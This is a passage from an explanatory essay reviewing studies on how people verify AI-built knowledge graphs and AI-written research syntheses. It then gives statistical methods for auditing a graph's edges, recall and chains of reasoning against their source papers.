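LinkQ could also draw its results as a graph, but no participant used this as their main view. They all preferred a table, and some thought the graph would mainly be useful for presentations. The view that looked most like a knowledge graph therefore probably did little to persuade anyone, which fits the failed attempts to show that charts make people believe a claim.

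People can be critical of an AI-built graph when asked to judge it piece by piece. In *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026), experts rated a graph of course concepts that an AI system had built to help diagnose students' errors. They considered 95.7% of the nodes at least somewhat valid, but only 60.9% both valid and meaningful, and they accepted roughly two-thirds of the edges. Their ratings don't show how many faults they missed. These experts also had to judge every item, whereas a referee can read past an edge without judging it.

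### Less trust, but no more editing

Making people more sceptical of an AI system doesn't necessarily change what they do with its output. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks research papers and AI answers into separate claims. Although the interface isn't a knowledge graph, it links the claims in an answer to matching claims and evidence in the papers, much as a graph with provenance links would. It also lists relevant claims that the answer may have left out.

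In the study, 26 NASA researchers each did two tasks, aiming to spend about 20 minutes on each. In one, they edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, they edited a draft defending one of those papers against possible criticism. They used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other. Clicking a sentence in the simpler interface showed the passage it came from, so participants had links to the sources in both tasks.

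| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they changed about as much of the draft as they did without it. The differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the other two differences were not.

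Lack of time probably explains part of this. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. One participant reported relying on the AI more because there was so little time to check it. Even a sceptical referee with a deadline the next morning could easily do the same.

The editing measure is also a poor guide to how many errors people accepted. Changing "shortened" to "lengthened" would reverse a finding but hardly affect the score, while rewriting a correct paragraph would affect it a lot. One participant left the text unchanged but asked the system questions to check its accuracy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess whether the edits improved the drafts. People's scores varied so widely that a study of 26 people could have missed a moderate change. The researchers excluded another 12 participants for reasons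 such as rushing through the tasks, entering gibberish or being unable to engage because the system was slow.

The fall in trust may have come from irritation with PaperTrail's interface rather than from the evidence it displayed. Some participants complained that PaperTrail was slow or cluttered, and with both interfaces, people who found the interface easier to use also tended to trust the AI more (correlations of 0.73 and 0.74). Lower trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the drafts more than they should have.

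With the simpler interface, people who rated their trust in the AI higher also left more of its draft unchanged, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was only 0.06 when the same people did similar work with PaperTrail.

This is a reason for caution about *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 63 people about CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers write systematic reviews. CoSLR requires a person to make or approve decisions on the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. The participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes, then said how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

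On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues take the 22 highest ratings to mean that about a third of participants would accept the output without checking it. That goes somewhat beyond what the question asked, because people can say they trust a summary and still check it before putting their name to a published review. No one in the study completed a full review, and the survey didn't record whether people read what they approved. In their comments, several participants asked for stronger manual checks, and some wanted clearer links to the papers.

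Among people who identified as researchers, 30% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 43.5% of the others. The survey was too small to show whether this difference was real. People who gave higher ratings also expected CoSLR to save them more time, although none of them had used it long enough to know, so some of the ratings may reflect general enthusiasm for AI. The survey is a reason to doubt that everyone will check an AI-written synthesis carefully, but journals can't use it to estimate how many referees would skip the checks.

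### Displays that help people find errors

Other studies suggest that a good display can make people better at finding errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One format was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as highlighted text, as something like computer code, or as a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as the edges connecting them.

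| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did better with all three interactive formats, including graphs, than with plain text, and they were no slower. This suggests that putting reasoning into a graph doesn't generally make people stop thinking.

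The first column of results needs careful reading because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The share of wrong steps identified is better evidence, because a student can't locate an error just by calling every solution wrong. On that measure, the graph's advantage over plain text was larger, at 19 percentage points.

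Whether the graph itself helped is less clear, because accuracy scores did not differ reliably between the three interactive formats. All three showed the problem beside the solution, summarised the important numbers, marked them in matching colours and had controls for moving through the steps. Any of these features could have helped. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, step-finding and time, which is probably a copying error for at least two of them. The main finding doesn't depend on that result, because the separate comparisons with plain text favour the interactive formats.

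The students also had an easier task than a reviewer of the sleep graph. They knew they were looking for errors, and nearly every solution contained one, whereas the developers in *A Tale of Two Graphs* found faults in only 2.4% of edges. The students could check a solution using only what was on the screen, by comparing its numbers with those in the problem and redoing the arithmetic. A reviewer who sees "walking lowers sleep onset latency" has to open the paper to check it.

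The students' task was more like finding a contradiction inside a graph, such as the conflicting edges about yoga described earlier. The experiment suggests that a clear, interactive layout would help reviewers spot such conflicts, but it doesn't show that they would notice when an edge differs from its source.

### Refereeing with an AI system's report

In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied actual peer review. Their system splits a paper into claims and looks for evidence about each one in the paper, in related research and, where possible, in the results of running the authors' code. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Its report is an annotated list rather than a graph, with the flawed claims first and each judgement linked to its evidence.

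Ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers, most from machine-learning conferences and journals. Three students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with a report from FactReview, and one with a report from Codex, a general-purpose AI agent.

| Help with the review | Known issues found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 |
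| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

Reviewers found one known issue every 17 minutes on their own and one every 2.6 minutes with FactReview, including the time spent reading the report and checking its evidence. This suggests that AI assistance does not simply make reviewers careless.

The speed suggests that reviewers relied heavily on the system, probably accepting its judgement on most claims, particularly those it labelled as supported. The researchers chose the 36 papers from a set of 60 that averaged about 122 claims each. Checking 122 claims in 25 minutes would allow about 12 seconds per claim, with no time left to read the paper or write the review.

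Relying on the report was reasonable if the goal was to find more problems in less time, but some of its labels were wrong. In a separate test on 300 papers, FactReview labelled 6.8% of the claims with known problems as supported. Yue and colleagues do not report how often reviewers accepted such mistakes, or whether people working alone would have caught them. A reviewer might find nine problems with the report's help and miss a tenth because that claim is labelled as supported.

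The list of known issues may also favour FactReview somewhat, because the researchers started with candidate claims proposed by its own software. People then checked these against the papers, removed invalid ones, added missing ones and decided which had problems. This should have corrected many of the software's mistakes, but the list could still contain more of the kinds of claim the software is good at finding. Counting known issues also leaves out any mistaken objections reviewers made.

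In another part of the study, participants examined FactReview's judgements on points that did not appear in the human reviews. After looking at the paper and the evidence, they accepted 84.6% of these judgements and rejected or remained unsure about the rest. They accepted a smaller share of Codex's judgements (72.9%). They were therefore at least somewhat selective, although in this part the researchers had asked them to assess each judgement.

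FactReview directs people to claims that may be wrong, but a reviewer of an ordinary knowledge graph, like the sleep graph, has to work out where to look. The study is better evidence for giving reviewers a separate list of suspected problems than for giving them a graph.

### Help with checking and reassurance

The type of help may matter more than whether the information appears as a graph or as text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people judge whether an AI system's answers were right. Some people had only the source document as a PDF, some also had a language model's explanation, and others had the PDF and passages that software had selected.

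People given the explanation trusted the AI and accepted its answers more than those who had only the PDF. The explanation also recommended a decision, and relying on it inappropriately led people to miss errors. People given the selected passages accepted fewer answers and tended to reject too many. The researchers speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it.

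A reviewer who sees only a short passage beside an edge could react in the same way. The passage about evening walks might confirm the relation without showing whether the effect depends on insomnia. The cautious response is to open the paper, because rejecting the edge at once would remove a real finding from the synthesis, and accepting it would leave out the condition.

This comparison also suggests why the other studies' results differed so much. The interactive maths displays let students compare the problem and the solution side by side. FactReview gave reviewers specific objections and the evidence for them. LinkQ's diagram of its steps could show that the system was following a sensible procedure, but not that the answer was right. An AI-written explanation has a similar weakness, because it can make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

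This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Participants ranged from undergraduates to NASA researchers, and tasks from arithmetic to peer review. PaperTrail also fits the explanation poorly, since it gave people evidence to compare and they still edited no more than before. Time and a clumsy interface may account for that, but the study can't separate those causes.

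### What people learn when AI does the work

Most research on offloading to AI measures learning, skill or self-reported behavior, and offers little direct evidence about catching errors. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this work, including an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI system, then wrote advice for a friend without help. Those who used AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful.

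Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search the web have to open several pages and put the information together themselves, whereas the AI system does this for them. A co-author who reads AI-written summaries instead of the 100 sleep papers might similarly know less about the studies, and so have less to compare the edges with. But the experiment didn't test how well people find errors, so it can't show how many more she would miss.

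Cash and colleagues also describe a study of high-school students learning mathematics. Students who could get an AI system to solve their practice problems did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. A third group used an AI tutor that asked about their understanding and helped with gaps without giving them the answers. This group did no worse on the test than students who had never used AI, so the harm depended on how much of the work the AI did.

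Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In one study, doctors performing colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before they had an AI detection tool. In the three months after they got it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. Cash and colleagues say the drop may be a loss of skill. Because the study compares two periods, differences between the patients could also have contributed.

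If reading papers closely is a skill that needs practice, referees who always start from a graph could get worse at it. But no one in these studies reviewed a graph, and even a reviewer who reads papers well might not open them. Cash and colleagues worry more about particular skills than about basic abilities such as working memory, and they think it is too early to know the long-term effects.

A small study by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, is somewhat more relevant to checking. Students and academic staff at a German institute answered surveys and maths problems in three rounds over about six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round. In the last round, 95.2% answered the easiest problem correctly, but only 47.8% answered the hardest correctly. On the hardest problem, confidence that the AI's answer was right was 34.6 percentage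 points higher than accuracy. People were less confident that they could prove the answer was right.

That resembles a reviewer who accepts an edge but couldn't say what would confirm it. The evidence is weak, though, because the study had no comparison group and relied on volunteers who already used AI heavily. The confidence questions were also only for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the confidence and accuracy figures may describe partly different people.

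### Do the predictions hold for AI-built graphs?

None of these studies compared how many errors people find in an AI-built knowledge graph and in ordinary text making the same claims. LinkQ's graphs did not come from AI extraction, and the students' reasoning graphs showed arithmetic. PaperTrail and FactReview display lists of claims, while CoSLR produces written reports. Applying any of the results to the sleep graph therefore takes some inference.

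| Prediction | Closest evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Some people accept plausible wrong output, even after a warning | Li and colleagues saw participants explain away wrong answers | Supported, but with no reliable estimate of how often |
| People can become more sceptical without changing what they do | Martin-Boyle and colleagues found less trust but similar editing | Some support |
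| A clear structure makes errors within it easier to find | Zhou and colleagues found better results with interactive formats | Supported for maths, though not for graphs in particular |
| People believe a claim more because it appears in a graph | LinkQ's users preferred tables, and the maths students did well with graphs | Not supported |
| AI help makes reviewers find fewer problems overall | Yue and colleagues found the opposite | Not supported for reports that point out problems |
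| Missing findings are harder to notice than wrong ones | One LinkQ user accepted an empty result | Untested |
| Reviewers miss more wrong edges when such edges are rare | The maths students saw mostly wrong solutions | Untested |
| People who receive a graph notice fewer faults than people who build one | None of these studies compared the two | Untested |

The broad pattern from the older experiments seems to carry over. People sometimes accept what an AI system gives them without checking it, and some do so even when they have reason to doubt it. However, the older experiments can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because LinkQ's users had different information and tools, and often had a page they could open to check.

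Even the LinkQ study provides little evidence about over-trust, because whether people trust too much depends on how much checking the stakes justify. Li and colleagues told participants that they would not be graded on correctness. Accepting a wrong answer about *Gladiator* had no consequences, so skipping the check may have been a sensible use of time. Referees may behave differently when a mistake could affect patients or their own reputation, but they may behave much the same if no one will find out what they checked.

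The most encouraging results come from conditions in which errors were relatively easy to find. The maths students had the problem beside the solution, and FactReview's users had a list of suspected faults. Reviewers have neither kind of help when a graph is missing a condition or a null result, or when five of its 2,000 edges are reversed. Reviewers of the sleep graph can reasonably expect it to help them spot two edges that contradict each other, but these studies give no reason to expect it to help them notice a missing age group.

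## How to audit a knowledge graph against its sources

The maths students found errors more easily when they could see the problem beside the solution. A reviewer can do something similar with a knowledge graph by opening the source passage for an edge and asking a fixed set of questions about it. In a full audit, the reviewer does this for a random sample of edges and for every edge the conclusion depends on. The reviewer also searches for findings missing from the graph and checks any argument that joins several edges.

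Before starting, the reviewer should save a copy of the graph and its source papers, because an error rate describes only one version of a graph. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026) describes an automated audit of a graph built from official documents. The audit began by freezing the graph's tables, the source files and the lists it would sample from. The paper separately reports later results, which used extra sources.

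### Checking one edge

A reviewer can check the edge "walking lowers sleep onset latency" in six steps:

1. Open the passage and read the paragraph around it. If the passage doesn't mention the finding, look for it elsewhere in the paper before rejecting the edge.
2. Compare the two things named in the edge with those in the paper. Similar names may refer to different measures, and one node may cover several kinds of exercise.
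3. Compare the relation. "Lowers", "prevents" and "predicts" are different claims, and so are "lowers" and "may lower".
4. Check the direction by reading the edge as a sentence from the start of the arrow to its end.
5. List the conditions on the finding, such as who took part, how much they walked and what the researchers compared them with. See which ones the graph keeps, then read the rest of the results for anything that limits the finding.
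6. If the edge makes a causal claim, find out whether the study could support one. The methods section should show whether researchers assigned people to walk or only observed who did.

The example edge has the right relation and direction but fails the fifth step, because it has lost the conditions on the finding.

Numbers and strength of wording need the same care as conditions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorts the errors in AI answers about heart disease by type. The types include a changed dose or cut-off, a correct statement applied to the wrong patients, "should be considered" turned into "is recommended", and a reference to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim.

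Software can help with the second step. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises what genes do from published papers. Genes often have several names, so the system applies fixed rules to catch summaries that describe the wrong gene. The paper describes these rules as a "tripwire", not a measure of whether a summary is correct, so someone still has to read the source.

The sixth step can reveal a problem that comes from the paper, not the AI system. Suppose a paper reports a survey but says in its abstract that walking "lowers" sleep onset latency. The edge matches the passage, yet the survey can't show that walking was the cause. The reviewer should record separately whether the edge is faithful to the paper and whether the study justifies the claim. Editing can fix an unfaithful edge, but a faithful edge from a weak study may require a change to the synthesis's conclusion.

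Published accuracy figures don't always distinguish between whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) count a statement as correct if it is true in the real world, and ask checkers to consult several sources where possible. By that standard, an edge could be correct even if its own passage doesn't support it.

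An edge should count as fully correct only if it passes every test. In *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), two people checked 400 records about research papers that software had extracted and accepted. At least 90% of the records passed each of the five tests, but only 87% passed all five. The checkers worked separately and couldn't see the software's verdict. A third person settled their 62 disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

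Even careful checkers disagree. When three people judged whether passages supported 1,000 of Acharya and colleagues' climate edges, any two of them gave the same answer about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the edges were correct. The lowest-scoring pair agreed on 94.6% of edges, but two people who each said "yes" as often as they did would have agreed on about 86% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

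(0.946 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.6.

If reviewers disagree on 5% of edges, 100 checks would produce five disputed edges, more than the 2.4 errors expected if 2.4% of the graph's edges are wrong. A second person should therefore check every edge the first rejects, and some that the first accepts, before anyone reports an error rate.

### A random sample and the edges that matter most

A random sample gives every edge the same chance of selection, so the reviewer can use it to estimate the error rate of the whole graph. But it may include few of the edges that support the main conclusion. If 40 of the sleep graph's 2,000 edges support the conclusion about walking, a random sample of 100 will include only about two of them, so the reviewer needs to check all 40 as well.

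To find those edges, the reviewer can list each finding that the manuscript's conclusion relies on. The list should include edges that contradict the conclusion. If the authors dismissed an edge for "walking delays sleep", their conclusion depends on that edge being wrong or irrelevant.

The reviewer should report the two sets of results separately. Suppose 2 of the 100 random edges are wrong and so are 5 of the 40 behind the conclusion. The best estimate of the whole graph's error rate is 2%. Pooling the checks would give 7 out of 140, or 5%, which describes neither the graph nor the conclusion. For the same reason, the estimate should exclude edges that the reviewer opens because they look odd.

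### How many edges to check

At the 2.4% error rate in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, 48 of the 2,000 edges would be wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain 2.4 of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is

0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

A clean sample limits how many errors a graph is likely to have, but it doesn't show that the graph has none. If a share u of the edges is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for u gives an upper bound on the error rate. For 60 checks, the bound is 4.9%, because a graph with a higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives almost the same answer. In a graph of 2,000 edges, an error rate of 4.9% would still mean nearly 100 errors.

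The table assumes that each check takes two minutes and always gives the right verdict.

| Random checks | Time | Upper bound if none are wrong | Chance of finding none if 2.4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 hour | 9.5% | 48% |
| 60 | 2 hours | 4.9% | 23% |
| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3.0% | 9% |
| 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Measuring an error rate precisely takes many more checks. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs roughly

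n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d².

For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 checks. This assumes a very large graph. For a graph with N edges, the number falls to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N). For the sleep graph, that is about 372 checks, which would take more than 12 hours.

A referee rarely needs that much precision. The published error rates range from about 1% to 12%, and checking 60 edges is usually enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 12% one. The chance of finding two errors or fewer is 98% if 1% of edges are wrong, but only about 2% if 12% are wrong.

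When a sample contains few errors, the choice of formula for the confidence interval matters. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, is the observed accuracy plus or minus a margin. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) give an example in which someone checks 30 statements from a graph that is 90% accurate and happens to find them all correct. The Wald margin is then zero, which implies that the graph is certainly perfect, and a rule to stop once the margin is small would end the audit there.

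They tested the method 1,000 times on a graph that was 99% accurate. The Wald interval should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but it did so only 20% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For the 30 correct statements, the Wilson interval for accuracy runs from 89% to 100%. If a reviewer of the sleep graph finds 3 errors in 100 checks, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, or about 20 to 170 wrong edges. The Wald interval would start below zero.

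For a sample of 60 with no errors, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 6.0%, compared with the 4.9% given earlier. The Wilson figure is higher because the interval allows for error in both directions, while the simpler bound covers only how high the rate could be. A reviewer can use either, but should say which.

Neither figure is the probability that the graph is right. *Decisions at the end of the world* makes this point about its own interval, which describes only how much results vary between samples of sources. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, prefer a method that gives the probability that the error rate falls within a range, provided the reviewer states a starting assumption. If the reviewer assumes that every error rate is equally likely at the start, 60 checks without an error leave a 95% chance that the true rate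 is below 4.8%. The older method gives nearly the same number here, but most readers mistake its interval for this kind of probability.

### Sampling by paper to save time

A reviewer can save time by checking several edges from each of a smaller number of papers. If each of the 100 papers contributed 20 edges, a random sample of 100 edges would come from about 64 papers. The reviewer could instead choose 20 papers at random and check five random edges from each. If it takes ten minutes to become familiar with a paper and two minutes to check each edge, the first method takes 14 hours (64 × 10 + 100 × 2 = 840 minutes), and the second takes 6 hours and 40 minutes.

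Gao and colleagues developed this approach for statements that share a subject. Once a checker has worked out whether "Michael Jordan" means the basketball player or the computer scientist, they can check several statements about him quickly. The researchers estimated that identifying each new subject takes about 45 seconds and checking each statement takes about 25 seconds. On a graph about films, grouping statements by subject cut the checking time from 3.53 hours to 1.4 hours. The two methods gave similar estimates of the graph's accuracy, 90% and 88%.

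*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports a similar saving when experts checked whether software had matched biomedical terms to the right concepts. A check took about 13 seconds when the term was the same as in the previous check and 25 seconds when it was different. Neither study grouped statements by paper, but a reviewer who has to read each paper's methods and results would probably save even more time by checking all the statements from one paper together.

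When papers differ in their number of edges, a paper with 40 edges should be twice as likely to be selected as one with 20. The reviewer then checks the same number of edges from each selected paper and averages the papers' error rates. If every paper had the same chance of selection, edges from papers with few edges would count for too much.

The drawback is that edges from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. If the software misread a table, all five edges from that paper may be wrong, and checking the fifth adds little to what the first four have already shown. Marchesin and Silvello account for this with the "design effect":

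design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of edges checked per paper, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within a paper are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different papers, and 1 if each paper's edges are either all right or all wrong. The reviewer can estimate ρ from the sample.

Suppose ρ is 0.2. With five edges per paper, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so 100 checks provide as much information as about 56 independent ones (100 ÷ 1.8). To match 100 independent checks, the reviewer would need 180 edges from 36 papers. This would take 12 hours, compared with 14 for scattered edges, so most of the time saving is lost. If ρ is above about 0.28, sampling by paper takes longer than sampling single edges for the same precision. Martinelli and colleagues' comparison omits the extra checks because it uses the same number for both methods.

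Spreading the checks over more papers lowers the design effect. Checking two edges from each of 50 papers would reduce it to 1.2, although the reviewer would have to open more papers.

### What a language model can do

It's tempting to have a language model check all 2,000 edges and report the error rate. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tried this with four models and found that their estimates could be as much as 45% away from the true value. On a graph that was 85% correct, one model accepted 52% of the true statements and 18% of the false ones. It would therefore have put the graph's accuracy at

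0.85 × 0.52 + 0.15 × 0.18 ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

The models had to answer from memory, and newer ones would probably do better. Access to the source also seems to help. When given the passage, the model in Acharya and colleagues' test agreed with the majority of the three human checkers on 97.7% of edges.

A model can still pass wrong claims and fail correct ones. Human reviewers in *GRID* rejected 12.4% of the edges the model judge had passed and accepted 27.9% of those it had failed. In the heart-disease study, an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected confirmed 59 as hallucinations. Many of the others were correct according to another source or a different version of the guidelines, or the checker had made a mistake.

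Marchesin and colleagues grouped statements by the models' estimates of how likely each was to be true, then had people check a random sample from each group. Because people decide which statements are correct, a poor model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result. The method took 11% to 54% less checking effort than sampling without groups or grouping by the number of statements about each subject.

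Suppose a model doubts 200 of the sleep graph's edges. The reviewer checks 50 of these and finds 15 wrong (30%), then checks 50 of the other 1,800 and finds one wrong (2%). The estimated number of errors is

200 × 0.30 + 1,800 × 0.02 = 60 + 36 = 96,

or 4.8% of the graph. More than a third of the errors are among the edges that the model trusted, so a reviewer who opened only the doubtful ones would miss them. The estimate of 36 depends on a single error in 50 checks, though, so the true number could easily be much lower or higher.

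### Looking for findings that are missing

To estimate recall, the reviewer has to start from the papers instead of the edges. One way is to choose a few papers at random and have someone who hasn't seen the graph list every finding about exercise and sleep, including findings of no effect. The reviewer then compares the finished list with the graph. Someone who has already seen the edges may look for those findings and miss others.

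The reviewer should compare the graph with its sources by meaning rather than wording. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* points out that a document has no single correct graph, because a system can divide and word the same facts in different ways. For example, "Evening walks shortened the time taken to fall asleep" might appear as one edge or several. If the graph includes a finding but not its conditions, the reviewer should record the finding as incomplete rather than missing.

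Suppose five papers contain 40 findings and the graph has 30 of them. Estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 86%. The real uncertainty is greater because the findings come from only five papers.

The pattern of omissions may matter more than the total. Suppose 32 of the 40 findings are effects and eight are null results. If the graph has 30 of the effects and none of the null results, its recall is 94% for effects and zero for null results. A synthesis based on it would make exercise look more effective than the papers do. A reviewer who sees this pattern should suspect the schema, and can ask for the edges that the system extracted but later discarded.

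Recall varies widely between systems. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) took facts from a set of articles and tested whether the relevant part of each system's graph supported them. The share of supported facts ranged from 48% to 95% across five systems. The top system scored well partly because it copied long stretches of text into its nodes, which keeps the facts but does little to organise them. The paper's own system came second, at 90%. A language model judged whether each fact was supported, and a fact counted as missing if the search failed to find it, so the scores depend on the judge and the search as well as on what the graphs contain.

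Model judges may also overstate recall. In *GRID*, people disagreed with 21.4% of the model's verdicts that a fact was present in the graph, but only 4.8% of its verdicts that a fact was missing. A person should therefore confirm at least some of the matches a model reports.

A small random sample of papers can reveal a common fault, such as the loss of all null results, but it will usually miss a rare one. If three of the 100 papers found that walking made no difference, a random sample of five has only a 14% chance of including any of them. The reviewer should also search the text of all 100 papers for "walk" and related words, then read every paper that reports a result about walking. Reading these papers tests the conclusion about walking much better than reading the same number chosen at random.

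The audit in *Decisions at the end of the world* also searched the sources directly. It drew samples of 240 source units to measure coverage, and its review of missed relations added 19 pairs to one part of the graph. Of 84 claims that the audit had rejected, the sources supported 79 under a different label, and the other five were quarantined. Deleting a wrong edge without looking for the correct version can leave a real relation out of the graph.

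None of these checks can find a relevant study that isn't among the 100 papers. The reviewer has to repeat part of the literature search to find one.

### How errors spread along a chain of edges

Some arguments join several edges. An invented example runs from evening walking through stress, cortisol, body temperature and alertness to the time taken to fall asleep. It has five edges, and one wrong edge is enough to break the argument. If each edge has a 97.6% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

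0.976⁵ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If errors are independent, a chain of five edges has a 95% chance of being entirely correct when 99% of the graph's edges are correct, but only a 53% chance when 88% are. A graph can therefore be a poor basis for long arguments even if its individual edges are fairly reliable.

Five correct edges may still not make a sound argument. The link between walking and stress might come from a study of students, the link between stress and cortisol from a study of rats, and the link between alertness and sleep from a study of older adults. Each edge may match its paper, but no study has shown the whole sequence in any one group. The reviewer should write the population and other conditions beside each edge and check whether they are compatible.

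Errors are independent if finding one wrong edge doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. Merging two measures that share a name breaks this assumption. Sleep researchers use "sleep latency" for the time someone takes to fall asleep at night, but also for the result of a daytime nap test. Falling asleep sooner at night is an improvement for someone with insomnia, while falling asleep very quickly in the nap test is a sign of excessive sleepiness. Suppose the system merges the two into one node with 60 edges, 20 of which come from nap tests. That single mistake misplaces 20 edges, so a reviewer who finds one of them has good reason to suspect the other 19.

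This doesn't necessarily make any one chain less reliable. If each of five edges has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are correct is 88% if no two errors occur together, and 97.6% if the errors always occur together. The greater danger is that several chains that agree may look like strong support but can all fail for the same reason. Suppose three separate five-edge chains support the conclusion about walking. If errors are independent, the chance that all three chains contain one is about 0.15% (0.114³). But if all three pass through a node that has a 2.4% chance of combining two different things, the chance that they all fail is at least 2.4%, or 16 times as high.

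Checking each edge on its own can also miss a bad merge. For example, one passage might say that poor sleep the night before lowers "sleep latency" in a nap test, and another that lower "sleep latency" at night helps people with insomnia. Both edges match their passages, but together they suggest that a bad night's sleep helps people with insomnia. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the passages behind the two edges that meet at each node and check that both refer to the same thing there, which takes four comparisons for a chain of five edges.

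A list of the names the system merged makes the audit easier. Merging is so common that nobody could check every case in a large graph. In one test, Abolhasani and colleagues' system reduced 638 mentions of things in three technical standards to 285 nodes. But the system logs its merges, so a reviewer could look up only the few that affect the main argument.

Dependence between edges can also save work. Martinelli and colleagues point out that a curator who finds a term matched to the wrong concept can correct all its mentions at once. This works if the term always means the same thing, but for "sleep latency" it would repeat the original mistake. *KGEval* (2016), an early method for estimating a graph's accuracy, uses people's verdicts on some statements to infer whether related ones are correct. Marchesin and Silvello warn that a wrong inference can spread in the same way and bias the estimate.

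After the authors split a wrongly merged node, the reviewer should recheck every chain that passed through it. The earlier sample describes the graph before the correction, so a new error rate requires new checks on the edges that changed. If the authors only add edges, Gao and colleagues' method allows the reviewer to keep the old results and sample just the additions. For example, if 5% of the original 2,000 edges are wrong and so are 12% of 500 new ones, the rate for the enlarged graph is

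(2,000 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.12) ÷ 2,500 = 6.4%.

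## How to arrange a review so that the checks are made

A referee who knows how to audit the sleep graph may still not do it. Comparing the 40 edges behind the conclusion with their passages takes 80 minutes, and nobody sees whether the referee opened the papers. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. An editor or a review team's leader can make the checks easier to do and harder to skip. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from other tasks, such as choosing food or judging AI-written plans.

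### Record a view before seeing the graph

Before opening the graph, a referee can spend ten minutes writing down what evidence the conclusion about walking would need. The list might include trials in adults over 65, separate results for people with and without insomnia, and studies that found no effect. A referee who has just listed studies that found no effect is more likely to notice if the graph has none.

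A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people and makes them think before they accept an answer. Doctors already used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) then tested them as a remedy for over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI system was right 75% of the time about which ingredient to remove.

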